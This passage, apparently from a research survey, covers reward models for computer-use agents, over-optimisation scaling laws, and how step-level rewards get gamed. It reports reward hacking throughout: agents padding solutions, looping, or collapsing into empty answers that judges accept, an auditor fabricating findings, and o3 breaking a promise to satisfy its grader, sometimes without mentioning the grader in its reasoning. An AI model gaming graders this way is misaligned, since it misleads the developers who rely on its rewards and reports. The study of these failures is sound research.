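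| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all attempts | 76.7 | 86.1 |
| Balanced accuracy, all attempts | 79.4 | 86.3 |
| Accuracy, hard subset | 39.4 | 60.2 |
| Successes accepted, hard subset | 97.7 | 66.3 |
| Failures rejected, hard subset | 14.1 | 57.6 |
| Balanced accuracy, hard subset | 55.9 | 61.9 |

On the hard subset, accuracy rose by almost 21 points but balanced accuracy by only six. Most of the gain came from making the judge stricter on a set that is mostly failures. On the full benchmark, balanced accuracy rose by seven points, so the judge did become better at telling successes from failures. The 35B judge performed about as well as the 9B judge, so training a larger one in the same way would probably not solve the problem.

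If all the strong judges make the same mistake, labeling by agreement adds it to the training data as a confident label. Sun and colleagues found that judges tend to fail on the same attempts, and that a majority vote of the top three was only about one point more accurate than the best single judge. On CUAStepBench, which a different team built, OS-Shepherd-9B had an F1 of 68.4 for whole attempts, compared with 74.2 for SeekJudge-9B and 82.2 for the human expert.

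*Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents ExeVRM, a judge that receives the instruction and a video of the attempt, with one screenshot per step, but not the agent's reasoning or list of actions. To fit long recordings into the model, the researchers remove large plain areas of the screen and areas that haven't changed since an earlier frame.

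They trained it on about 53,000 recordings. Many were successful demonstrations, so they had to create failures by having GPT-5.2 write a new instruction that fit the same screens but did not match the recorded actions. For a recording of the Revenue task, it might ask for the "Cost" column instead. GPT-5.2 also marked the step where the mismatch became clear. They added real failed attempts by OSWorld agents as further examples.

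The 8B version of ExeVRM was 84.7% accurate and accepted 87.7% of successful attempts, compared with 75.0% and 66.5% for GPT-5.2. The test set came from the same project as ExeVRM, and GPT-5.2 is a strict judge, which partly explains why it accepted so few of the successful attempts. A recording paired with an instruction for another task may also be easier to reject than an attempt that meets every requirement but the last.

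The Universal Verifier of Rosset and colleagues uses a more elaborate procedure and no specially trained model. It writes a list of criteria for the task before it receives any information about the attempt, then selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. On web attempts labelled by outside annotators, it wrongly accepted 8% of failures, while an earlier judge based on GPT-4o accepted 60%. It accepted only 1% of failures on an internal set, but Rosset and colleagues had used that set to develop the verifier. Its strictness also led it to reject about 31% of successes in each set.

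### Where the errors come from

Reward models accept some bad actions partly because they lack evidence from later in the attempt. In the tests on *CUARewardBench*, GPT-5 rejected 61.6% of bad actions when given the record up to the action and 86.0% when given the whole attempt. The whole-attempt prompt also sets stricter standards, so later evidence accounts for only some of this difference.

Shang and colleagues tested the point more directly by changing only how their method divided an attempt. It rejected 73.2% of bad actions when steps were grouped by subgoal, 47.0% with fixed windows of five screenshots, and 50.0% with the entire attempt in one group. A PRM apparently needs the later steps that belong to the same subgoal, and can miss mistakes when it has to judge each action against the whole task. The PRM of He and colleagues judges each action without any later evidence.

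Too many screenshots can also make a judge less accurate. Wan and colleagues took 123 attempts whose outcome a single screenshot could settle, and always gave the judge that screenshot. As they added other screenshots from the same attempt, F1 fell from 68 to 61. The judge accepted slightly more of the real successes, but the share of its acceptances that were correct fell from 56% to 45%. Noise images that took up the same space did not have this effect, so the cause was the competing content, not the length of the input.

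This experiment used one small model. Sun and colleagues found no clear trend when they varied the number of final screenshots given to judges from one to sixteen. In their test, an extra screenshot could also give the judge new evidence, which may have offset any distraction.

Judges can also lack information about the software or about the result of a task. *CUARewardBench* describes an agent that was asked to enlarge the text on the screen and instead magnified the whole display. The judge accepted this because it lacked the information that Ubuntu has a separate setting for text size. In another task, the agent had to compress an image to less than 600 KB, but no screenshot showed the file size. A better model could avoid the first mistake, but no judge could have verified the second task from screenshots alone.

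A judge may also be more lenient towards agents from its own model family. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* reports that GPT-5-mini, given a simple prompt, wrongly accepted 37.5% of its own family's failures and 10.7% of other agents' failures. Across all six judging methods in the study, however, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B was harsher on its own family than on others. The evidence is too mixed to say whether this leniency was a problem when He and colleagues trained Qwen agents with a Qwen model as the PRM.

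Some errors are random. When Sun and colleagues reran the same judge on the same attempts with some randomness in its output, 6% to 9% of the verdicts changed. They also found that verdicts depended more on the agent's written account than on the screenshots, so a judge can repeat the agent's mistakes about what it has done.

### Why a test score may not hold up in training

A benchmark tests a judge on a fixed set of attempts by agents that were not trained to satisfy that judge. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on a benchmark can mislead if the agent in training produces outputs very different from those in the benchmark.

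*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared test scores with results in practice for reward models that score text. The scores were a good guide to how well a reward model could pick the best of several answers. They also helped somewhat in choosing a reward model for reinforcement learning, but one with a high score could still give poor results if it came from a different model lineage than the model being trained.

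A judge with a mediocre benchmark score can still be useful for training. SeekJudge made many errors on CUAStepBench, but in Wan and colleagues' training runs it was on average at least as good a source of reward as execution checks.

Training favours whatever the judge accepts, including failures that look like successes. If such failures become more common, a judge's results on the hard subset of *OSReward* may predict how well it works in training better than its results on the full benchmark do.

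The problem can go unnoticed even when a PRM's test score is nearly perfect. Suppose that 10 of the 100 wrong steps in our case are pastes into the wrong sheet, and that a PRM accepts all ten but judges the other 990 steps correctly. Its accuracy is 99% and its recall is 90%. An agent trained with this PRM gets a lower reward for every mistake except the wrong paste. If the agent stops making the other mistakes and makes this one ten times as often, its next 1,000 steps will include 100 wrong pastes, all of which the PRM will accept. The PRM's accuracy will then be 90% and its recall zero, the same as for a PRM that accepts everything.

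## What happens when a learned reward is optimised too far

In the last example, the PRM missed one kind of mistake, and training made that mistake common. Most measurements of this effect come from text models, because these experiments need no live software and researchers can easily score many answers. Later studies followed the approach of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022).

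### A gold model in place of people

To see when the true reward stops rising, researchers would need people to judge a model's answers repeatedly during training. The differences are small, so each measurement would take many judgments. Gao and colleagues avoided collecting these judgments by using, as the true reward, the scores from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model.

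They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers to ordinary text instructions, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. They then trained the proxies, which were smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

Gao and colleagues optimised a language model against one proxy at a time and tracked the gold score, which they did not use in the optimisation. In some experiments they used best-of-n selection, which generates n answers from the language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In others they trained the language model without a KL penalty, using PPO, the algorithm that GUI-Shepherd used. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

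One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it picked a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked a pothole, which had a higher gold score than the sponge. Gold scores for single questions are erratic like this, and their rise and fall becomes smooth only when averaged over many questions.

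### The two curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting model, and let R be the true reward, set to 0 for the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold scores well:

Best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly it erodes. Their values depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods.

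To find the peak for reinforcement learning, take the derivative of R with respect to d and set it to zero:

α − β log d − β = 0

This gives log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1)

At the peak, the term in brackets equals β, so the true reward there is β × d. The true reward returns to zero when log d = α/β. That distance is e (about 2.7) times the distance to the peak, whatever the constants are.

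With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.3, the curve looks like this:

| Distance d | True reward R |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.59 |
| 10.3 | 3.09 (peak) |
| 15 | 2.81 |
| 20 | 2.03 |
| 28 | 0.0 |
| 35 | −2.33 |

The curve is fairly flat around its peak, so stopping a little early or late loses little of the improvement, but training for much longer loses all of it. In these experiments, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of updates. If the true reward peaked after 100 updates, the model would be no better after about 270 updates than it was at the start.

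For best-of-n selection, the same steps put the peak at d = α/(2β) and the return to zero at twice that distance. But d grows very slowly with n, because the KL divergence is only log n − (n − 1)/n. Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives d = 2.4, and picking the best of 60,000 gives 3.2. Gao and colleagues chose their formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to 60,000, which is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data they already had.

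The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start of optimisation, because its slope there is infinite. Gao and colleagues also didn't find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score, so a developer who can see only that score can't use it to tell where the true reward peaks.

KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing reinforcement learning with selection. Reinforcement learning used far more of it for the same gain. When the results were plotted against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

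### Larger reward models and more data

For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted reward models of every size, while β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. A small change in β has a large effect in the formula. With α at 1, lowering β from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from 10.3 to 20.1 and raises the true reward there from 3.1 to 5.0.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Reward models trained on fewer did little better than chance, whatever their size. Training on 8,000 different comparisons clearly improved the models, but going through the same 2,000 four times did not.

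Gao and colleagues found what they call weak evidence that reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons are about equally robust to optimisation. This is more encouraging than the results of *RewardBench 2*, in which a high test score did not guarantee good training. But Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models had fewer ways to differ, because they all had the same architecture and learned from the same gold model.

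The size of the model being optimised had little effect on over-optimisation. A 6-billion-parameter model started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. Only two sizes were compared, so this is weak evidence that stronger models exploit a reward no faster.

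Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also describes how often GPT-4 prefers the answers of models trained this way, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Its law relates the amount of preference data to the performance achievable with a given amount of optimisation, and it explains 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The paper tests the law with best-of-n selection and with a method that shifts probability towards high-scoring answers.

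A gold model, whatever its size, has the drawback of being correct by definition, while real labels can be wrong. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, describe a 2017 experiment in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback only appeared to grasp a ball, by placing itself between the ball and the camera. A person who judges a computer-use agent from its screenshots could make the same kind of mistake. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their curves leave out this source of over-optimisation.

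### Why the true reward falls

Part of the explanation is selection. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus an independent random error that averages zero. Answers with high proxy scores will tend to be good ones, but they will also tend to be ones the proxy overestimated. If the true reward and the errors both follow normal distributions, an answer's expected true reward above the average is

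(proxy score above the average) × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(error))

When the proxy's errors have the same variance as the true reward, an answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is on average only 1 point above average in true reward. When the errors have a quarter of that variance, it is 1.6 points above. The proxy therefore overestimates the true reward of answers selected for their high scores. This selection can't cause the fall in true reward, though, because a higher proxy score still means a better answer on average.

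Gao and colleagues expect that the fall comes mostly from training the model to produce answers unlike any in the reward model's data. Among ordinary answers, longer ones may be better, so the reward model learns to score them higher. Training then produces answers far longer than any in that data, and the reward model still scores longer answers higher after extra length has stopped helping. This is their interpretation of β, and they did not isolate the effect in an experiment. It fits their finding that β shrinks as reward models grow, if larger reward models are more robust on unfamiliar answers.

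Besides length, such features include formatting and emojis, according to *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). The paper also notes that the reward model usually stays fixed while the model it scores keeps changing. For a computer-use agent, the feature might be reopening a finished sheet to check it. If agents that did this usually succeeded in the PRM's training data, the PRM could reward an agent for reopening sheets even when there is nothing to check.

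Developers can instead retrain the reward model on fresh answers, so that it again scores answers like those it was trained on. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add βd log k to the true reward. With the illustrative values, four rounds would add about 4.3 at the old peak. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. Retraining also does not help with overestimation through selection, which they associate with α.

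### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse and colleagues asked whether a proxy could ever be safe to optimise without limit. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is the expected total reward. If there is no such pair, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it can never lower the true reward.

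Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth the same to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, even though the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the proxy also rewards the bedroom equally, it is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse choice of rooms above a better one.

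This robot always makes the same choice, but Skalse and colleagues proved that the limits on unhackable proxies are much stricter when policies can act at random. Over the set of all such policies, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or give every policy the same value, which makes it useless. Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy doesn't loosen these limits. Useful unhackable proxies that rank policies differently from the true reward are guaranteed to exist only for a finite set of policies.

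The Revenue task shows how a reward that never ranks a worse result above a better one can still favour the worse agent when results vary randomly. Suppose the designers value a correct result at 1, a correct column in a sheet with the wrong name at 0.5, and an untouched file at 0. An execution check that gives 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else never reverses that order. One agent always gets the column right but misnames the sheet, while another does the task perfectly 10% of the time and otherwise does nothing. Their average scores on the check are 0 and 0.1, but their true average values are 0.5 and 0.1, so training on the check would favour the second agent even though it is worse.

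The theorem gives no reason to prefer a program over a PRM, since almost any proxy is hackable in this sense. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards can't be safely optimised without other precautions, and they recommend testing the resulting policy before using it. They also note that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition counts every pair of policies that the proxy ranks wrongly, including policies that training would never reach. The proof covers only finite environments and rewards that depend on the current state and action.

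*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) attributes a less strict definition to Laidlaw and colleagues. Under this definition, a proxy reward is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than a reference policy, such as the starting model. The definition covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under the reference policy. In the illustrative curve above, the true reward starts to fall at a distance of 10.3, but the agent becomes worse than its starting model only beyond 28.

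### Errors that training can find

The harm from a hackable proxy therefore depends on whether the agent finds the proxy's errors during training. The October 2026 survey by Gupta and Joshi has the broadest evidence on this, mostly from language models that solve mathematics and coding problems.

Random errors in the reward mostly slow learning. In one theoretical analysis, the speed of learning is proportional to J, the share of the reward signal that remains after such errors. The model learns nothing when J is 0 and gets worse when J is negative. Experiments on code were consistent with this. In another study, researchers flipped the rewards for half of all questions, which makes J zero, and the model stopped learning.

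A model that learns more slowly can still end up worse if training stops after a fixed number of updates. In a study with a fixed budget and a KL penalty, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model and the amount of noise. An unusual training setup may have caused part of that loss.

The collapse that Egashira and colleagues caused with planted false acceptances also happens with ordinary judges. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of the model's outputs became the same empty phrase because the judge accepted it. With a different judge, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed within about 170 training steps, mostly into blank answers. Such errors can also occur without a neural network, as on logic puzzles scored by a fixed program, where the proxy and the true reward began to diverge at about step 250.

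Models don't find every error in a learned reward. In one experiment, researchers planted eight biases in judges. Models began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. Models took longer to find biases that had less to do with the task.

Imitation can teach a model to hack before reinforcement learning begins. In another experiment, researchers first trained six models on recorded solutions, of which only 1.2% contained hacking. Two of the six began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. The same could happen to computer-use agents, since their demonstrations could include a few hacks that the judge scored as successes.

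A grader's accuracy before training only roughly predicts how training will turn out. In one of the surveyed studies, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. The best judge on *OSReward*, at 89.7%, falls between these ranges, though there is no reason to expect the same thresholds to apply to screenshots. One process reward model withstood a direct search for inputs that would fool it, but a language model still learned to exploit it during training.

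A verifier's accuracy can also fall as the model it judges improves. One verifier that worked without a reference answer rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one, presumably because the strong model's wrong answers look more convincing. This measurement did not involve reinforcement learning, so it only suggests that a fixed PRM might become less accurate as its agent improves.

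Gupta and Joshi acknowledge that this evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few of the trained models had more than 32 billion parameters. As of September 2026, they had found no study of how verifier errors affect agent training.

### From single answers to agents

*OpenWebRL* nevertheless provides some evidence that agents behave similarly. Its run with a weaker judge reached a higher training reward but a lower success rate.

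Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5 as an auditor, an agent that investigates another model over several turns to uncover unwanted behaviour. They first scored each investigation on its own, either by how concerning its findings were or by whether it had found a planted behaviour. The auditor learned to hack both rewards by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it had not established. A judge that compared two investigations of the same target proved more robust. Both hacked rewards scored whole investigations, so a multi-turn agent can exploit a reward that doesn't score individual steps.

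The numbers from text models are less likely to carry over to computer-use agents, because KL divergence adds up over the steps of an attempt and computer-use attempts are long. If a PRM picks the best of five actions at each step, as Web-Shepherd did, d is at most about 0.9 for one step but can reach 4.9 over thirty steps, which is more than the distance from picking the best of 60,000 complete answers. A distance that is safe for single text answers is therefore weak evidence of what is safe for an agent, particularly one that trains without a KL penalty.

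Agents can also move outside the reward model's training data by reaching new screens. When an agent changes its clicks, it changes the screens it sees, whereas a text model's instructions stay the same however its answers change. Collecting fresh attempts in each round, as PRO-CUA does, gives the agent practice on the new screens but doesn't make the reward model any more accurate on them.

It also matters whether the score has an upper limit. Gao and colleagues used scores without one, so training could always raise them further. PRO-CUA's PRM gives only 0 or 1, which limits how far training can raise the score. But that limit offers little protection if the PRM accepts wrong actions, as the collapse in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* showed.

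The decline can also be sudden. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Alexander Pan and others on reinforcement learning with hand-written proxies in a range of environments. Optimising the proxy led to hacking in five of nine settings. In some cases the true reward rose along with the proxy and then collapsed. A developer who checks the true reward only occasionally could miss the turning point.

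### Training models to follow the grader

Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. A capable model might work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. It could then apply the same strategy to new graders, rather than relying on a habit that happens to suit one.

A reward-seeking model is hard to recognise because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, it behaves exactly like a model that follows their intentions. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore test models in cases where what the grader rewards conflicts with what the developers want. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

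Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. Any difference in their behaviour would show whose preference influences the model more. The researchers used documents because a model might disbelieve the same claims in a prompt, or take them as a sign that it was being tested.

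They applied this to an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement learning run, which aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows the percentage of the time each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 78 |

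A second set of tests makes it less likely that the late version had simply absorbed the documents better. Across 14 coding evaluations, Højmark and colleagues gave the grader and other parties, such as users, opposite preferences about coding style. The grader's preferences tended to have more influence as training went on, though this trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. When the documents described a disagreement between two parties other than the grader, the results changed comparatively little.

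Højmark and colleagues compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained on reward hacking, which had learned to cheat on tests. On average, the original shifted towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points, and the version that cheated shifted by 86. Learning to exploit one reward may therefore make a model more inclined to follow graders' preferences in other settings.

Reading a model's reasoning would catch only some of this. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of attempts but wrote about it in only 30% to 32%, so in at least some attempts they took such actions without mentioning the grader.

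These results are measurements, but they come from one run of o3 and one other model, with beliefs that the researchers had planted. Højmark and colleagues also forecast that reward-seeking will increase as developers scale up reinforcement learning and models learn more about their own situation.

Some theoretical work suggests the same. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of compute, favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, led to a similar hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate after training if the environments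 were diverse enough.

Simple counting shows why variety could have this effect. If training consists of 10,000 attempts in a single environment, a trick that works only there and a general habit of working out what the grader rewards could each earn reward 10,000 times. If the attempts are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local trick can earn reward only 100 times, while the general habit can still earn it 10,000 times.

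Developers of computer-use agents have good reasons to want varied training tasks. Wang and colleagues' agents, for instance, improved as the number of tasks grew. If the prediction holds for computer-use agents, the variety that helps them handle new software could also make them quicker to exploit a new grader. This remains a hypothesis, because Højmark and colleagues tested coding and honesty, not work in graphical interfaces.

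## How rewards for single steps can be gamed

An agent can learn to exploit step rewards by trial and error, without working out how its grader scores steps. This is possible because the formula that turns step scores into a training signal can itself reward adding or omitting steps, even when the PRM's individual scores are reasonable.

### Sums, means and minimums

Suppose an agent completes a short task in six steps, and the PRM gives each step 0.7. Another agent scrolls up and down for thirty steps, and the PRM gives each scroll 0.5 because scrolling looks neither clearly right nor wrong. The table shows what these and two other attempts would earn under three formulas.

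| Attempt | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six useful steps at 0.7 | 4.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Thirty idle steps at 0.5 | 15.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Six useful steps at 0.7, six harmless ones at 0.9 | 9.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| One harmless step at 0.9, then stop | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If training maximises the sum, scrolling scores higher than doing the task. A bonus of 5 for success would raise the useful attempt to 9.2, still less than 15. Discounting, which multiplies the reward by another factor of γ at each later step, narrows the gap but may not close it. With γ = 0.9, the idle attempt earns about 4.8 and the useful one 3.3.

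Using the mean step score removes the reward for length alone, but the agent can still raise the mean by adding any step that scores above it. For example, if a six-step attempt has a mean of 0.7, adding six harmless steps that score 0.9, such as reopening a finished sheet to check it, raises the mean to 0.8. If the reward is the minimum step score, extra steps can lower it but never raise it, so the safest attempt is to take one harmless step and stop. Both methods therefore need another incentive to finish the task, usually an outcome reward.

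The process version of GRPO standardises the scores across the group before adding them up. An idle step then lowers the agent's reward if it scores below the group's average but still raises it if it scores above, so the standardised sum has the same weakness as the mean.

PRO-CUA avoids both problems by comparing only candidate actions for the same screen, so the length of the attempt doesn't affect the calculation. But its reward also ignores long-run consequences. If the PRM gives a high score to opening the Format menu on one screen and to closing it on the next, training can reinforce both actions. The agent could then open and close the menu until it reached the step limit, and no single score would reflect the loop.

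### Rewarding progress

Reinforcement learning agents learned loops like this long before language models. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described an agent that learned to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for moving towards a goal but did not penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that potential-based rewards avoid such incentives. For a step from situation s to situation s′, the added reward should be

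F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each situation. Suppose γ is 1, and opening a menu raises Φ from 0.4 to 0.6. The agent earns 0.2 for opening the menu and −0.2 for closing it, so repeatedly opening and closing it earns nothing overall.

Over a whole attempt, the intermediate values cancel in the same way and leave Φ(last situation) − Φ(first situation). Every attempt at a task starts from the same situation. If the designers also give Φ the same value at the end of every attempt, usually 0, the added rewards change every total by the same amount, so they can't affect which attempt is best.

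Ng and colleagues proved that adding F to the true reward leaves the best policy unchanged for any Φ. They also proved that any other kind of change, apart from rescaling the reward, may make a worse policy look best unless the designers know more about the task. Other changes can be safe for a particular task, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the best policy, or find it quickly. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for some learning algorithms, adding F has the same effect as starting with different estimates of how good each action is. A good potential can therefore speed up learning, but a bad one can slow it down by giving the agent wrong initial estimates that it has to correct.

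A PRM that scores whether each step is good doesn't meet the theorem's condition. If it gives 0.5 for opening the menu and 0.5 for closing it, the agent earns 1 each time it goes through this loop. Rewards derived from a potential Φ would add up to 0 over the loop, so no choice of Φ can produce these scores. The same is true of any PRM that never gives negative scores, unless it gives 0 to every step of every loop.

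A difference in predicted progress can meet the condition, because the prediction can serve as Φ. But the theorem applies when such differences are added to a true reward, and ProgRM uses them as the reward itself. Together they amount to a learned outcome reward spread over the steps, so an agent can still gain reward by ending on a screen that the model wrongly scores as nearly complete.

Setting the final value of Φ to 0 would remove that incentive, but every attempt would then earn the same total unless there were a separate outcome reward. The theorem's protection therefore applies only when a developer combines the differences in progress with a trustworthy outcome reward.

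### Models that pad their solutions

The clearest experiments on these formulas come from mathematical reasoning, where a step is a line or paragraph of a written solution. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists meaningless repetition, too few steps and reasoning without solving the problem among the common forms of reward hacking.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of padding in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained a small language model with PPO, giving it 5 points for a correct answer plus the sum of a PRM's scores for the steps. To train the PRM, they had another model continue each partial solution eight times, and labelled the latest step correct if any continuation reached the right answer. The table shows the trained language model's percentage accuracy on a standard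 set of mathematics problems.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 24.9 |
| Correct answer only | 30.6 |
| Correct answer and summed step scores | 11.2 |
| Correct answer and standardised step scores | 29.7, later 12.4 |
| Correct answer and clipped step scores | 30.3 |
| Correct answer and "Delta" step scores | 30.7 |
| Correct answer, with both changes to the step scores | 31.4 |

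Summing the step scores left the model far worse than before training, even though correct answers still earned a bonus. The model filled its solutions with short, useless steps, some just a single word or an emoji. Even steps scored as low as 0.12 added to the total. One solution earned 146.42, which took well over a hundred steps because the PRM gives at most 1 point per step. Standardising the scores only delayed the decline, as one would expect if some useless steps score above average.

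The clipped version subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with 0:

r = min(score − η, 0)

With η at 0.7, each idle step in the earlier example would earn −0.2, so thirty of them would total −6. The harmless steps at 0.9 would earn nothing. Padding no longer increases the reward, but an empty attempt gets 0, the highest possible step reward, so trying the task can earn more than that only through the bonus for a correct answer.

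The Delta version gives each step its score minus the score of the next step. The sum of these differences from any step onwards is that step's own score, so later padding can't increase the credit for earlier steps. Delta resembles a potential-based reward but subtracts in the opposite direction. Each step's credit still depends on the score the PRM gives that step, so the theorem of Ng and colleagues doesn't cover Delta.

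The two changes removed the harm but added little benefit. Gao, Xu and colleagues used them together on six models and compared the results with training that rewarded only correct answers. When the models sampled their answers with some randomness, accuracy was 0.4 to 1.8 points higher with the changes. When the models always chose the likeliest next token, the difference ranged from −0.4 to +0.9 points.

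Gao, Xu and colleagues also tested two simpler remedies, dividing the scores by the number of steps and subtracting a fixed penalty for each step, but these were less reliable. When they repeated the last sentence of a genuine solution enough times, the padded solution received a higher reward than the original under both formulas.

Padding also appears when the formula uses a fraction of correct steps. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a PRM that explains its judgment of each step and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. One of the rewards they tested with GRPO was

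r = 0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y

where n is the number of steps, k is the number the PRM marks as correct, and y is 1 if the PRM accepts the solution and 0 otherwise. The model learned to break simple operations into many steps. At training step 80, it solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps. By training step 270, it took 39 steps to reach the same answer.

Suppose the PRM marks two of the 19 steps as wrong. If the model splits the other 17 into 37 correct steps, the fraction of correct steps rises from 17/19 to 37/39, which adds only 0.02 to the reward. But if the PRM accepts every solution in a group, GRPO's standardisation can turn that small difference into a large update.

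This reward performed worst of the four formulas that Rahman and colleagues compared. The best formula, which averaged 44.0% accuracy on three tests, reinforced a step only when the PRM's rating of the step agreed with its rating of the whole solution. Without a penalty for extra steps, this formula also led to padded solutions. The PRM missed more of the errors in long solutions, so almost every step in an accepted solution kept its positive advantage.

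### Replacing the sum with the minimum

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) proposed PURE, a method that trains on a solution's lowest step score. The motivation is that people who use a PRM to choose among finished solutions commonly rank each one by its worst step, while reinforcement learning adds the scores up. PURE approximates the minimum by multiplying each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T). When T is small, nearly all the weight falls on the worst step.

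The paper illustrates the difference with a solution from training. The model plans how to rotate a complex number in the first three steps and carries out the calculation in the other six. The table shows the PRM's scores and the resulting advantages, with T at 1 and without the usual subtraction of a group average.

| Step | PRM score | Advantage with the sum | Advantage with PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
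| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | +2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | +1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | +0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (first error) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Summing the rewards reinforces the three planning steps and discourages everything after them, including the correct fourth step. A model trained this way learns to plan without calculating. In one response, it described seven stages of solving a trigonometry problem but never worked out a number. PURE discourages all nine steps, as an outcome reward would for a wrong answer, and discourages the first error most.

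With the sum, a 7-billion-parameter model's training collapsed after 25 steps. By training step 80, the model's average accuracy on five tests had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. Checking the final answers to a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse.

With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The model averaged 48.3% on the five tests (the paper prints 49.3%), the same as a model trained only on checked answers. On one of the tests, models trained with the PRM needed about 30% as many training steps to match the accuracy of the model trained on checked answers. These results come from the best saved version of each model, so a developer who relied on the PRM alone would also need to know when to stop training.

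### Models that leave steps out

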